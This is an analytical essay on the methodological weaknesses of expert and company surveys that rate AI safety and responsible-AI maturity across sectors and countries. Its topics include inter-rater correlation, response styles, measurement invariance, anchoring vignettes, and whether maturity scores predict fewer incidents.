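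About half of the respondents to the 2023 survey worked at AI companies. Schuett and colleagues found that this group agreed more strongly with the statements (1.54 on average) than academics did (1.16), and suggested that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. But averaging the results in their appendix over the 50 statements gives about 1.42 for company staff and 1.45 for academics. The appendix counts 11 academics and the main text 13, which could hardly account for the difference. Until somebody explains it, it is safest to assume that both groups agreed with the statements about equally strongly.

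Outsiders have to infer practice from what companies publish. When Schuett and colleagues discussed monitoring, they found public statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none from Anthropic, and wrote that they "strongly suspect" Anthropic did the same. They were probably right, but a survey that asked experts to rate practice would collect dozens of such guesses and present them as data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, still lists how far companies keep their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence.

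### Fifty opinions or twenty?

If 50 outsiders have read the same company documents, their 50 ratings contain much less information than 50 independent observations would. Experts who work together also share opinions. While their survey was still open, Schuett and colleagues held a workshop for the people they had invited to take it, and 21 attended. The workshop was about how to create best practices, which could easily have influenced those who hadn't yet answered.

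The usual correction divides the number of respondents by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of each group of like-minded people and *r* is the correlation between their answers. If the 51 respondents came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to 51 ÷ 2.2, or about 23, independent respondents. The group size and correlation are invented because nobody has measured them, but even a modest correlation greatly reduces the effective number of respondents.

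Some experts also contribute to more than one assessment. Stuart Russell answered the 2023 survey and grades companies for the Future of Life Institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge answered the same survey, is one of the Saeri study's many co-authors, and co-led a 2026 assessment of governments by the World Internet Conference. Yi Zeng, who also co-led that assessment, grades companies for the Future of Life Institute. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but when two of these assessments agree, they may be drawing on the same people's views twice.

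### Statements that are easy to agree with

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised the level of agreement, and a comparison of related statements supports them:

| Looser wording | Agreed | More demanding wording | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take "adequate measures" against espionage | 97% | Eventually match or exceed the security of intelligence agencies | 88% |
| Put "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models | 98% | Strongly consider offering powerful models only through an online interface | 76% |

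Adequate measures are difficult to oppose, because anyone who thinks a measure goes too far can call it inadequate or inappropriate. The statements also left out when companies should act, so one expert may have been thinking of the next year and another of a time when AGI is close.

Agreeing with any of the statements also meant favouring more caution, so experts who tend to agree with statements in general would have raised all 50 averages. That tendency may be more common in some countries than others. The experts didn't have to give up one practice to get another, and they proposed 50 more practices at the end.

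Making experts choose gives very different results. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to name the three AI risks that worried them most out of 24, and no more than 27% named any one risk. The same design would also suit questions about safety practices. A company would learn more from experts' choice of the three safeguards a developer should pay for first than from their support for all 50.

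### Do any expert surveys rate current practice?

Some expert panels have rated what organisations do now, though not in much detail. In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked their panel whether organisations were "sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities to address AI-related risks". *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% disagreed. The question covered every kind of organisation in every country, so a panellist who thought banks were doing well and hospitals badly had to give one answer for both.

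The panel's later work has moved away from this question. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact* (2026), the 2026 edition was about whether responsible AI should cover effects on the workforce, which is again a question about what organisations should do.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to a rating by sector, but its panel rated vulnerability to AI risks rather than safety practices. Using a five-point scale, the panel rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. The study defines vulnerability for companies and other actors as exposure to AI and sensitivity to harm, and the definition doesn't include safeguards. A bank with excellent controls is still exposed to fraud, so finance can get a high rating however good its safety practices are.

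| | Schuett and colleagues | MIT Sloan Management Review | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts rated | What AI companies should do | Whether organisations' risk management is keeping up | How vulnerable each sector is |
| When they answered | April to May 2023 | 2024 | September to November 2025 |
| Sample | 51 | An invited panel, size not stated | 272 |
| Response rate | 55% | Not stated | 20% where the team could track it |
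| "Don't know" | Offered | Not mentioned | Offered |
| Disagreement between experts | Number of people giving each answer | Share who disagreed, with quotations | Whether ratings met a rule for consensus |

How "don't know" answers are counted can change a result considerably. In the 2023 survey, a quarter of the experts chose "don't know" for the statement on a company-wide risk management framework. Schuett and colleagues included these experts when calculating that 57% agreed, but excluded them from the average score. Excluding them from both would raise agreement to 76%. Both figures are correct, but "don't know" answers would matter more in a survey of practice, because they would show how many experts had no basis for a rating.

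Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They didn't apply the same limit to sectors, so a disinformation specialist could rate how vulnerable farming or health care is to disinformation without having worked in either. The experts agreed most about sectors at the two ends of the scale, such as national security and accommodation. Their agreement could reflect good evidence, but people who have never worked in hotels could also agree because they share a general impression of them.

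Other researchers already use these ratings. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares them with how much US federal documents cover each sector, to find those where experts see high risk and the government has done little. This is a reasonable way to look for missing rules, but a sector with few federal rules may still have good safeguards.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 governments are prepared for risks from advanced AI. It uses public information instead of expert ratings and warns against reading the results as a ranking. Most of the countries did better on institutions than on technical evaluation or compliance checks, and fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment doesn't measure what companies in those countries do.

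Several other recent surveys have titles that sound relevant but ask about something other than safety practice. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how effective they thought 27 safety measures would be, whether or not anyone used them. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports forecasts for 2035 by foreign policy experts, only 5% of whom expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) covers a single sector, national security, but its main result is about how much risk of catastrophe professionals in that sector would tolerate.

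A rating of current practice would also go out of date faster than a recommendation. Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, seven months after their last round of questions. Expert ratings of OpenAI's published plans from May 2023 would have been out of date by December, when OpenAI published a much longer framework.

### The Delphi method and other partial remedies

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. Their first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and optional reasons. In October each expert saw how the whole panel had answered, along with the reasons, and could change their own ratings. The team repeated this in November.

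Because responses are anonymous, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without knowing it. The written reasons also expose misunderstandings. When the panel rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, the comments showed that some experts were rating harm to AI and others harm to people. A single round of ratings without comments would have hidden this difference behind an average. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts.

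The method is less helpful when one panellist knows something the others don't. Suppose nine outsiders believe a developer rehearses its shutdown procedure, and the tenth panellist works there and knows that it doesn't. She can give a low rating, but her confidentiality agreement stops her from explaining it. The other nine have no reason to change their ratings, and she may even raise her own to avoid standing out. If she does, the panel's ratings will be closer together after three rounds but less accurate overall.

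Experts can also drop out. In the Saeri study, 214 of the 272 (79%) completed all three rounds. If those who disagree with the majority are more likely to leave, the panel will seem to converge even if nobody changes their mind.

The rule for consensus also needs care. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly equal to it. They report that experts agreed most at the extremes. When rating the vulnerability of users, developers and other groups, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3. The rule partly explains this pattern. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, which nearly meets the 60% requirement, whereas the median can be 3 even if only a few experts chose 3.

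Asking about observed facts would improve a survey of practice more than any number of rounds would. In the 2023 survey, 78% of respondents agreed that developers should treat models that only their own staff use like models they release. For *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute instead asked companies which safeguards they require before wide internal use and gave them a list to choose from. A company can still give a false answer, but it can't answer with an opinion. Researchers could also ask individual experts about facts, such as whether they have seen the record of a shutdown drill in the past year.

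Experts could also rate only the sector or country they work in, but each rating would then rest on a much smaller sample. If 272 experts were spread evenly over 14 sectors, each sector would have about 19, and the margin of error for a share near 50% would be 22 percentage points even with random sampling. If they were spread evenly over 37 countries, each country would have about seven. People may also rate their own sector too favourably, or be unusually worried about it because they work on its problems every day.

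Asking experts how confident they are would help to separate knowledge from guesswork. Saeri and colleagues had experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm, so those who were unsure could spread them out. Experts could do the same for the share of hospitals that monitor their AI systems. But confident people aren't always right, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. It would make sense to include a few questions with known answers, such as how many of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have published a safety framework. If an expert is certain that the answer is eight when it is five, their answers to the questions that nobody can check should probably count for less.

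An average alone can hide disagreement. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities in AI reliability and security, reports how much the answers varied as well as the scores, and found the strongest consensus on evaluation, monitoring and detection. In the 2023 survey, two statements had almost the same average, 1.18 for avoiding hype when releasing models and 1.25 for not making powerful models freely downloadable unless the company can show that doing so is safe. Only one expert disagreed with the statement on hype, and 17 strongly agreed, but seven disagreed with the statement on downloadable models, and 29 strongly agreed. A regulator could expect little resistance on hype and a serious argument about downloadable models.

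## Comparing sectors and countries

Most rankings of sectors and countries come from surveys of companies, and they often contradict each other. In a survey from February and March 2024, Reuel and colleagues ranked Japanese companies among the leaders in organisational maturity. *Trust in AI* (2024), a March 2024 poll of 932 business leaders in nine countries by the British standards body BSI, ranked Japan last.

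The two surveys asked about different things. BSI's "AI maturity" means confidence and readiness to adopt AI, and only two of its 15 categories are about safety. A country's companies could easily be cautious about adopting AI and careful when they do, which would give them a low score in BSI's survey and a high score in the other.

### The regional rankings side by side

| Survey | When people answered | Order |
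|---|---|---|
| BCG | 2021 | Europe, then North America |
| BSI, readiness to adopt AI | March 2024 | India, China, United States, Australia, Germany, France, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Japan |
| Reuel and colleagues, organisational | February to March 2024 | North America and Asia ahead, Latin America last |
| Reuel and colleagues, operational | February to March 2024 | Similar averages everywhere |
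| McKinsey, first wave | 2024 | Asia-Pacific 2.2, North America 2.1, Europe 2.0, Latin America 1.8 |
| McKinsey, second wave | December 2025 to January 2026 | Asia-Pacific 2.5, Europe 2.3, North America and Latin America 2.2 |

BSI describes its scores as averages of people's answers, but they work like rankings. In each of the 15 categories, the nine countries get the same set of marks: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Japan's overall score of 1.1 therefore means it was at or near the bottom in almost every category, though it may have been only slightly behind the other countries.

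Europe led in 2021 and Asia has been at or near the top since, which could be a real change. Accenture's *Leapfrog with responsible AI* lists government initiatives in Asia from those years, including Singapore's testing framework and Japan's guidelines for business. But the surveys also define Asia differently. BCG counted Australia and New Zealand separately, and McKinsey left out China, which Reuel and colleagues included. Asia does well both with and without China, so China alone can't explain the result.

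Chance could explain much of the ranking of regions in McKinsey's second wave. If its 500 or so respondents were split evenly among the four regions, and the standard deviation was 1.0 as assumed earlier, the margin of error for the difference between two regions is about 0.25. Asia-Pacific's lead of 0.3 over North America slightly exceeds that margin, but its lead of 0.2 over Europe is within it.

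Latin America improved most between the waves, by 0.4, while North America improved by 0.1. The new questionnaire can't easily explain this difference, because every region got it. But comparing two changes involves four averages, each with its own error, so the margin of error is about 0.3, as large as the difference itself, and even this difference may be due to chance.

The 2024 surveys agree most closely on Latin America. The region had the lowest score in McKinsey's first wave, and Reuel and colleagues found that it had the lowest organisational average and the most companies with no safeguard fully in operation. They also write that many Latin American companies were at the lowest organisational level, but this must be a mistake, because their chart shows no companies from any region at that level.

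Accenture, using the same survey, reports that 12% of Asia-Pacific companies reached the top organisational stage, against 8% elsewhere. Accenture calls the 8% a global average in the text but labels it "rest of the world" in the chart, which fits the overall figure of 9% better. Five of the 22 countries were in Asia-Pacific, so the sample probably included about 230 companies from the region. The margin of error for the difference would then be nearly five points, so the four-point gap could be chance. The region's lead in managing the risks of generative AI, 7% against 1%, is too large to be chance. On operational maturity, fewer than 1% of Asia-Pacific companies reached the top stage.

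Asian companies also named more risks, 4.99 on average compared with 4.19 in North America. Operational scores fell by 0.65 points for each risk named, so this difference would lower Asian companies' average score by only about half a point.

### Which sectors lead?

McKinsey puts financial services and the technology, media and telecommunications sector ahead of other sectors. Reuel and colleagues name health care, life sciences, and communications, media and technology as strong sectors, and natural resources and utilities as weak ones. BCG found few significant differences between industries and concluded that a company's region predicted its maturity better than its industry did.

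Where figures are available, the leaders are only slightly ahead. In McKinsey's first wave, the top sectors averaged 2.1, compared with 2.0 for all organisations.

Reuel and colleagues published the share of companies at each level in 19 sectors. They don't state how many companies each sector had, but the percentages fit only certain numbers, from 44 in capital markets to 59 in retail, and these add up to exactly 1,000. Here are some of the sectors:

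| Sector | Companies | Organisational level 4 or 5 | Operational level 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 51 | 84% | 52% |
| Software and platforms | 57 | 77% | 51% |
| Health care | 55 | 75% | 56% |
| Banking | 55 | 71% | 42% |
| High tech | 50 | 70% | 53% |
| Natural resources | 52 | 67% | 36% |
| Utilities | 53 | 62% | 62% |
| Telecommunications, media and entertainment | 51 | 61% | 44% |
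| **All 19 sectors** | **1,000** | **72%** | **47%** |

(The operational column leaves out about 20 companies, probably because they named none of the risks that had a list of safeguards.)

Utilities have the second-lowest organisational result of all 19 sectors but the second-highest operational result, so they may not be laggards when judged by working safeguards. Telecommunications, media and entertainment has the lowest organisational result, although the text lists communications, media and technology among the leaders. Adding high tech and software raises the combined group to 70%, still slightly below the figure for all companies.

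The differences between sectors are about as large as chance alone would produce. If each company is given the midpoint score of its level, sector averages run from about 66 for telecommunications to 72 for life sciences, a six-point range. The paper's regression tables imply that organisational scores have a standard deviation of about 14. With that spread, samples of about 53 companies each would typically give a seven-point range even if all 19 sectors had the same true average. The operational scores vary more, but their range is also about what chance would produce.

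Reuel and colleagues compared groups one pair at a time, using a 5% significance threshold. Nineteen sectors make 171 pairs, so about eight or nine would appear significant by chance even if no sectors differed. The sectors may still differ, because real differences of two or three points would be hard to detect in samples this small. But the survey is not good evidence for ranking them, and BCG's finding of few industry differences is probably the better guide.

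### Regulation and company size

Reuel and colleagues suggest that some sectors lead because of tighter regulation and more innovation. Regulation does not seem to be the main reason. Banks and insurers are tightly regulated, but 71% of banks and 63% of insurers were at the top two organisational levels, compared with 72% of all companies.

Companies already under AI regulation seem to have scored six or seven points higher than those expecting none. Even if regulation caused the whole difference, a sector with 40 percentage points more regulated companies than another would score less than three points higher.

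Regional differences are also hard to link to regulation because laws can apply across borders. A company in São Paulo with European customers, for example, may follow the same rules as one in Paris. In McKinsey's second wave, 60% of respondents said that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, influenced their responsible AI practices, and many of them presumably worked outside Europe.

Size has a similarly modest effect. In the 2025 Australian index, organisations with at least 1,000 employees scored seven points higher than those with 20 to 99. If the share of large organisations were 40 percentage points higher in one country's sample than in another's, the gap between the two countries' scores would shift by about three points. In BSI's poll, medium-sized organisations scored higher than large ones (2.7 against 2.3), although BSI writes that larger organisations are more mature.

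Three points is not much for one company, but it is half the range between the sectors. Several small effects in the same direction could easily reorder a ranking.

### When the mix of companies creates the difference

A difference in the mix of companies can make two countries look different even when their companies do exactly the same things. In this invented example, large firms score 60 and small firms score 30 in both countries, but the researchers happened to reach more large firms in Country A:

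| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms in the sample | 80% | 40% |
| Small firms in the sample | 20% | 60% |
| Unweighted average | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = **54** | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = **42** |
| Average with both at 50% large | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = **45** | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = **45** |

The researchers get the last row by giving each group a weight equal to its target share divided by its share of the sample. In Country A, each large firm counts as 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 of a firm and each small firm as 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 firms. In Country B, the weights are 1.25 for large firms and about 0.83 for small firms. Weighting the firms this way removes the 12-point gap.

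Using the same 50% target for every country makes them comparable, but it doesn't give true national averages. To estimate those, the researchers would need to weight each sample by the country's actual mix of firms. If Country A really does have more large firms, its national average will be higher, which reflects the makeup of its economy rather than how carefully its firms manage AI.

Weighting also makes the results less precise. If Country A's sample has 100 firms, its average now depends heavily on 20 small ones, and the weighted sample is only as informative as an unweighted sample of 64 firms. Weighting can also correct only for characteristics researchers have recorded. If the firms in Country A sent the survey to their heads of AI governance and those in Country B sent it to their lawyers, weighting by size won't correct for that difference.

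The same problem can arise within a region. McKinsey gave India a score of 2.5 in the first wave, when Asia-Pacific as a whole averaged 2.2. If the rest of the region averaged 2.0, Indian companies made up 40% of its sample. Raising that share to 60% in the second wave would have lifted the regional average to 2.3, a third of the reported rise. McKinsey hasn't published the shares, so this is only a possibility. That survey had 759 respondents in 38 countries, an average of 20 per country, so most of its national scores would be too uncertain to rank.

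### Response styles and translation

People in different countries can also give different answers about the same practice. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, some prefer the ends of a scale, and others stay near the middle. These habits, called response styles, can distort rankings when they are more common in one country than in another.

In *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006), a study of 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found large differences between countries in how readily people agreed and how often they chose extreme answers. These differences were related to national culture. People also gave more middle answers and fewer extreme ones when the questionnaire was in English rather than their native language.

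Reuel and colleagues had their survey translated into the official languages of each country. Translation helps executives understand the questions, but translators had to find equivalents for "ad-hoc", "rolling out" and "fully operationalized", and a slightly stronger phrase for "fully operationalized" would make fewer people choose it. A common check is to have a second translator translate the text back into English, which catches changes in meaning but may miss changes in tone.

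Response styles, such as a tendency to avoid the top answer, would affect the survey's operational score much more than its organisational score. Suppose that in one country, a fifth of the executives who would otherwise give the top answer choose the second-best one instead. On the operational questions, only the top answer earns points, and about 35% of answers earn them, so the score would drop from 35 to 28. On the organisational questions, about a quarter of answers are top answers and the second-best answer still earns 75 points, so the score would drop by only about one point. Response styles could therefore hide real differences behind the similar operational averages across regions, or could make similar regions look different.

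A comparison of Ireland and the United States may show such an effect. PwC Ireland (2026) set its own results beside those from a US survey, probably PwC (2025), which questioned 310 business leaders:

| | Ireland | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "Very effective" at assigning roles and accountability | 28% | 52% |
| "Very effective" at monitoring | 16% | 45% |
| "Very effective" at training employees | 14% | 49% |
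| Controls on AI agents' access to data | 74% | 55% |
| Human oversight of AI agents | 72% | 52% |
| Evaluation and testing of AI agents | 37% | 52% |

American managers were far more likely to call their companies very effective, but Irish managers reported two of the three specific safeguards more often. One explanation is that Americans are readier to choose "very effective". Another is that Irish managers judge themselves by a higher standard, the EU's AI Act, for which only 14% felt fully prepared.

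The comparison has other weaknesses. The Irish report doesn't give its sample size, but nearly all its percentages are consistent with 43 respondents, in which case each figure could be off by 10 to 15 points. The list of safeguards may include some that were only planned. If the US answers are from 2025, the Irish companies also had more time to introduce controls on agents. Still, the questions about specific safeguards are the better guide to safety.

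### Measurement invariance

For a comparison of averages to be valid, the same score has to stand for the same practice in every country. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and test it in stages. In a simple model, an organisation's answer to a question is:

answer = *a* + *b* × practice + random error

Here, *a* is the starting point and *b* is how much the answer rises as practice improves.

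First, the researchers check whether the same questions belong together in each country. If questions about testing and monitoring measure one thing in Germany but two unrelated things in Brazil, a combined score doesn't mean the same thing in both countries. Next, they check whether *b* is the same in each country. If it is, they can compare relationships, such as whether larger companies have better practices in both countries. To compare averages, they also need *a* to be the same.

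Suppose *b* is 1 in both countries, but *a* is 10 in the first and 0 in the second because managers in the first rate themselves more generously. Two organisations with the same practice level of 50, one in each country, would then score 60 and 50. Surveying more companies would make this wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it, because every company in the first country has the same ten-point error.

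Reuel and colleagues mention cultural influences on the answers as a limitation, and BSI warns that people in different countries may have interpreted its questions differently. Neither reports a test of measurement invariance, nor do BCG and McKinsey. Such a test needs the individual answers and a reasonable number of respondents per group, which a survey with 20 or even 45 companies per country can't easily provide. Comparing four or five regions would be more realistic, though each region would combine several languages and cultures.

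### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also correct for differences in how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary cases, called anchoring vignettes. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues showed how much these vignettes can matter. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not.

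The researchers had also asked everyone to rate the influence of people described in several vignettes, including a man who lacked clean drinking water, couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Many Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. When the researchers measured each person's self-rating against that person's ratings of the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

A maturity survey could do the same. Every executive would read about an invented Company V, which has a response plan for AI incidents and can switch off its chatbot within ten minutes, but has never tried to switch off its six other AI systems. The executives would then rate both Company V and their own company from 1 to 5 for how well prepared they are. These results are invented:

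| Average rating | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Own company | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Company V | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Difference** | **0.5** | **1.0** |

Country B's companies are better prepared when measured against Company V, which executives in both countries rated. Country A's executives rated their own companies one point higher than Country B's executives rated theirs, but they also rated Company V 1.5 points higher.

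Subtracting the ratings treats the steps on the scale as equal, but they may not be equal. King and colleagues' simplest method uses only the order of the ratings. With one weak and one strong vignette, each executive's own company falls into one of five positions: below the weak company, level with it, between the two, level with the strong one, or above it. An executive who rates the weak company 3, their own 4 and the strong one 5 places their company between the two, as does one who gives 2, 3 and 4.

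The method works only if executives apply the same standard to their own company as to the invented one, and those who want to look good may not. They must also all understand the description in the same way. If executives in one country assume that an untested switch will work, and those in another assume that it won't, they are in effect rating different companies.

Vignettes help most with questions of judgement, such as how good the company's monitoring is, and add little to questions of fact, such as when it last held a shutdown drill. They take each respondent only a minute or two, so surveys used to publish national rankings should include them.

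### Companies under different laws

Even a perfectly calibrated scale can be unfair if it gives credit for a practice that is voluntary in one country and compulsory in another. The Future of Life Institute faced this problem when its AI Safety Index graded three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute writes that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It describes deferring to the government as passivity and advises all three to do their own safety research instead.

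Whether to give credit for obeying the law depends on the purpose of the score. A score meant to show how well a company's users are protected should count a working safeguard in full, even if the law requires it. Voluntary measures should get more weight if the score is meant to predict what the company would do about a danger that no law covers. Such predictions matter a great deal for the most advanced models, because laws tend to come after the technology. A single grade can't serve both purposes, so it would be clearer to report each safeguard and whether the law requires it.

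A law is also only weak evidence of a safeguard, because companies can break it. It is relevant only if it covers the same subject as the indicator. China's AI rules, as Accenture lists them, include provisions on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. A label on an AI-generated video may protect viewers from deception, but it doesn't show that the developer could shut a model down.

Some of the index's indicators may favour companies outside China. Three of the ten for information sharing cover a G7 reporting process, the EU's code of practice and commitments made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. China isn't a member of the G7, and a Chinese developer with few European customers has less reason to sign an EU code. But if reviewers weighted the indicators equally, these three would make up a twentieth of the overall score. Raising all three from an F to an A would add 0.2 points, which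 would bring Z.ai from 0.88 to 1.08, still below Meta's 1.32.

The legal environment doesn't fully explain the differences in scores. The three Chinese companies work under the same national laws, yet DeepSeek scored about half as much as the other two. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, where AI law is comparatively strict. The index shouldn't be used to rank countries, because Mistral is the only European company in it.

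In MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, 72% of an expert panel disagreed that international codes and standards were aligned enough for multinationals to apply responsible AI requirements throughout the organisation. A single maturity score for a multinational could therefore combine a strict programme in one country with a looser one in another.

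### When a ranking can be used

A ranking of sectors or countries is worth using if it meets these conditions:

- Every group answered the same questions at about the same time, and the publisher names the countries it left out.
- The researchers weighted the groups to the same mix of company sizes, and of sectors when comparing countries.
- The publisher gives the number of companies in each group and a margin of error, and treats groups that chance could have put in the other order as tied.
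- The researchers tested for measurement invariance, used vignettes or asked about facts that leave little room for interpretation.
- The score covers the practices that the reader cares about, which for safety means a separate score for safeguards.

None of the regional and sector rankings compared here meets all of these criteria, but they can still help researchers decide where to look more closely. For instance, Latin America's low scores in two separate surveys are a good reason to find out whether companies there lack safeguards, specialists or money.

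Even a sound ranking of sectors would be a poor basis for judging an individual company, because companies in the same sector differ far more than the sectors do. In the Stanford and Accenture survey, a company's sector explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in organisational scores. A randomly chosen company from the top sector, life sciences, would outscore one from the bottom sector, telecommunications, only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if sector made no difference.

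## Whether a higher maturity score means safer AI

A maturity score is useful for safety only if organisations that score higher later cause less harm. Researchers call this predictive validity. To test it, they would score a large group of organisations, wait a year or two, then measure the harm each one's AI systems had caused. They would also have to compare organisations whose uses of AI carry similar risks, because a hospital that uses AI to read scans can hurt more people than a shop that uses it to write product descriptions, whatever their scores.

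Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI, although one could be easy to miss in a field this new. A test would need a large sample. About 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's second survey reported an incident. Researchers would need about 550 high-scoring and 550 low-scoring organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%, and McKinsey surveyed about 500 altogether.

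Even a clear difference could have other causes, such as the models' limited abilities, which METR gave as the main reason for the low risk at Anthropic.

### Spending, maturity and profit

McKinsey reports that organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI had significantly higher maturity scores. They were also far more likely to report material benefits from AI, including an effect of more than 5% on earnings before interest and tax. McKinsey concludes that such spending is "not a tax on innovation but a key enabler" of lasting value.

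Profit is the wrong outcome for judging safety, since a company can make a lot of money from a system that harms some of its customers. The link may not even show that responsible AI raises profit, because company size could produce it. Stanford HAI charts how much organisations in the same survey expected to spend:

| Annual revenue | Expected to spend $25 million or more |
|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | About 2% |
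| $1 billion to $10 billion | 9% |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | About 13% |
| $30 billion or more | 41% |

If the four groups were equally large, 63% of the big spenders would come from the top group. $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion, but 5% for one that brings in $500 million. The threshold therefore mostly picks out very large companies, which also have more data, more engineers and more processes that AI could improve. McKinsey could test this explanation by comparing companies of similar size, or by dividing spending by revenue.

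Good general management is another possible cause. A company that plans carefully and hires well may get more out of AI and also run a better responsible AI programme, even if neither affects the other.

The link could also come from having one person answer both questions. An optimistic executive tends to overrate both the company's practices and its gains from AI. If this optimism accounted for 30% of the variation in each answer, the two answers would correlate at 0.3 even if real maturity and real gains were unrelated.

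The timing is also a problem, because Stanford HAI's chart shows expected spending, and money a company has yet to spend can't have caused profits it has already made. If McKinsey used the same answers, the link may partly run the other way, with companies that profit from AI setting aside more to manage it.

### Claims that mature companies have fewer failures

Several publications connect responsible AI with fewer failures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures* collects expert opinions on the subject. H&M's Linda Leopold, for example, argues that a programme counts as mature only if it works at the operational level as well as in policy. Her condition is sensible, but these opinions are about what ought to happen.

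*Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk* (Mills, Singer and colleagues) reports a survey of more than 1,000 executives by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review. Companies that prioritised scaling their responsible AI programme over scaling AI itself had nearly 30% fewer AI failures. However, these companies probably run fewer AI systems, and if they ran 30% fewer, each system would be failing just as often as elsewhere. Their failures also came to light sooner, which a smaller number of systems can't easily explain.

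In EY's global survey, companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles had experienced 30% fewer risks than those without. Principles alone seem unlikely to cause that difference, so they are probably a sign of something else about the company.

In another EY result, companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had an average of 4.5 of 10 "correct controls" in place, while those that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. This result is harder to explain away, because companies with good controls should notice more of their losses, which would push the result in the opposite direction. But a company that has just lost $10 million has learned which controls it lacks, so its executive may answer more honestly. EY also counted losses from missed sustainability goals.

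The most detailed claim comes from a technology services company. Infosys' *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025) scored 1,502 companies against Infosys's own standards, using answers from senior executives. "Leaders" met the standards in all four of its areas, "followers" met about three-quarters of them, and "beginners" met only a few:

| Group | Share of companies | Incident cost per AI initiative | Average severity (1 to 7) |
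|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 2% (25 companies) | $10,700 | 3.9 |
| Followers | 15% | $17,600 | 4.0 |
| Beginners | 83% | $17,600 | 4.7 |

(Another nine companies were "laggards", which had put hardly any of the standards into effect.)

Infosys highlights that leaders' costs were 39% lower. But followers had the same costs as beginners, despite meeting far more of the standards. If the standards reduced losses, followers should have had at least somewhat lower costs. The evidence for lower costs therefore comes entirely from the leaders, and the cost comparison covers only 1,029 of the 1,502 companies. If leaders were as likely as other companies to be included, it covers about 17 of them, so a single expensive incident could have removed much of their advantage.

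The severity ratings have the opposite pattern, dropping clearly from beginners to followers but barely from followers to leaders. This is slightly better evidence for the standards because it involves many more companies. But the same executives rated severity and answered the questions about practices, so optimism could affect both.

In McKinsey's second survey, 25% of respondents also said that responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% in the first. Yet only 8% said their organisation had experienced an incident, and another 5% didn't know. At least 12% therefore reported a reduction while also saying that their organisation had no incidents. Their policies may have eliminated incidents, but the share of organisations with incidents was also 8% in the first survey, so many of these answers were probably impressions.

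### Why better monitoring can raise the incident count

Suppose two companies each have 20 AI failures in a year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 20 |
| Share detected | 80% | 10% |
| Failures reported | 16 | 2 |

Company B looks eight times safer, but the only difference is that it misses more of its failures. A missed failure can go on hurting people for months, so B's customers are probably worse off.

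Now suppose Company B introduces proper monitoring. It fixes problems earlier, cuts its failures from 20 to 10, and detects 80% of those 10. Its reported failures rise from 2 to 8, so anyone judging by that count would think the monitoring had made the company four times as dangerous, even though its actual failures have halved.

Infosys found signs of this effect. Companies with higher scores had typically experienced five or more types of incident, while those with lower scores had typically experienced three or fewer. The very highest scorers, however, had experienced fewer types than other high scorers. Infosys suggests that companies identify more types of incident as they mature.

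Its figures on team size show how much the amount of AI in use matters. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams, but they had also worked on an average of 115 AI initiatives, compared with 93 at companies with medium-sized teams and 75 at those with the smallest. Their losses per initiative were therefore roughly 6% to 24% lower, depending on what share of the smaller teams were medium-sized.

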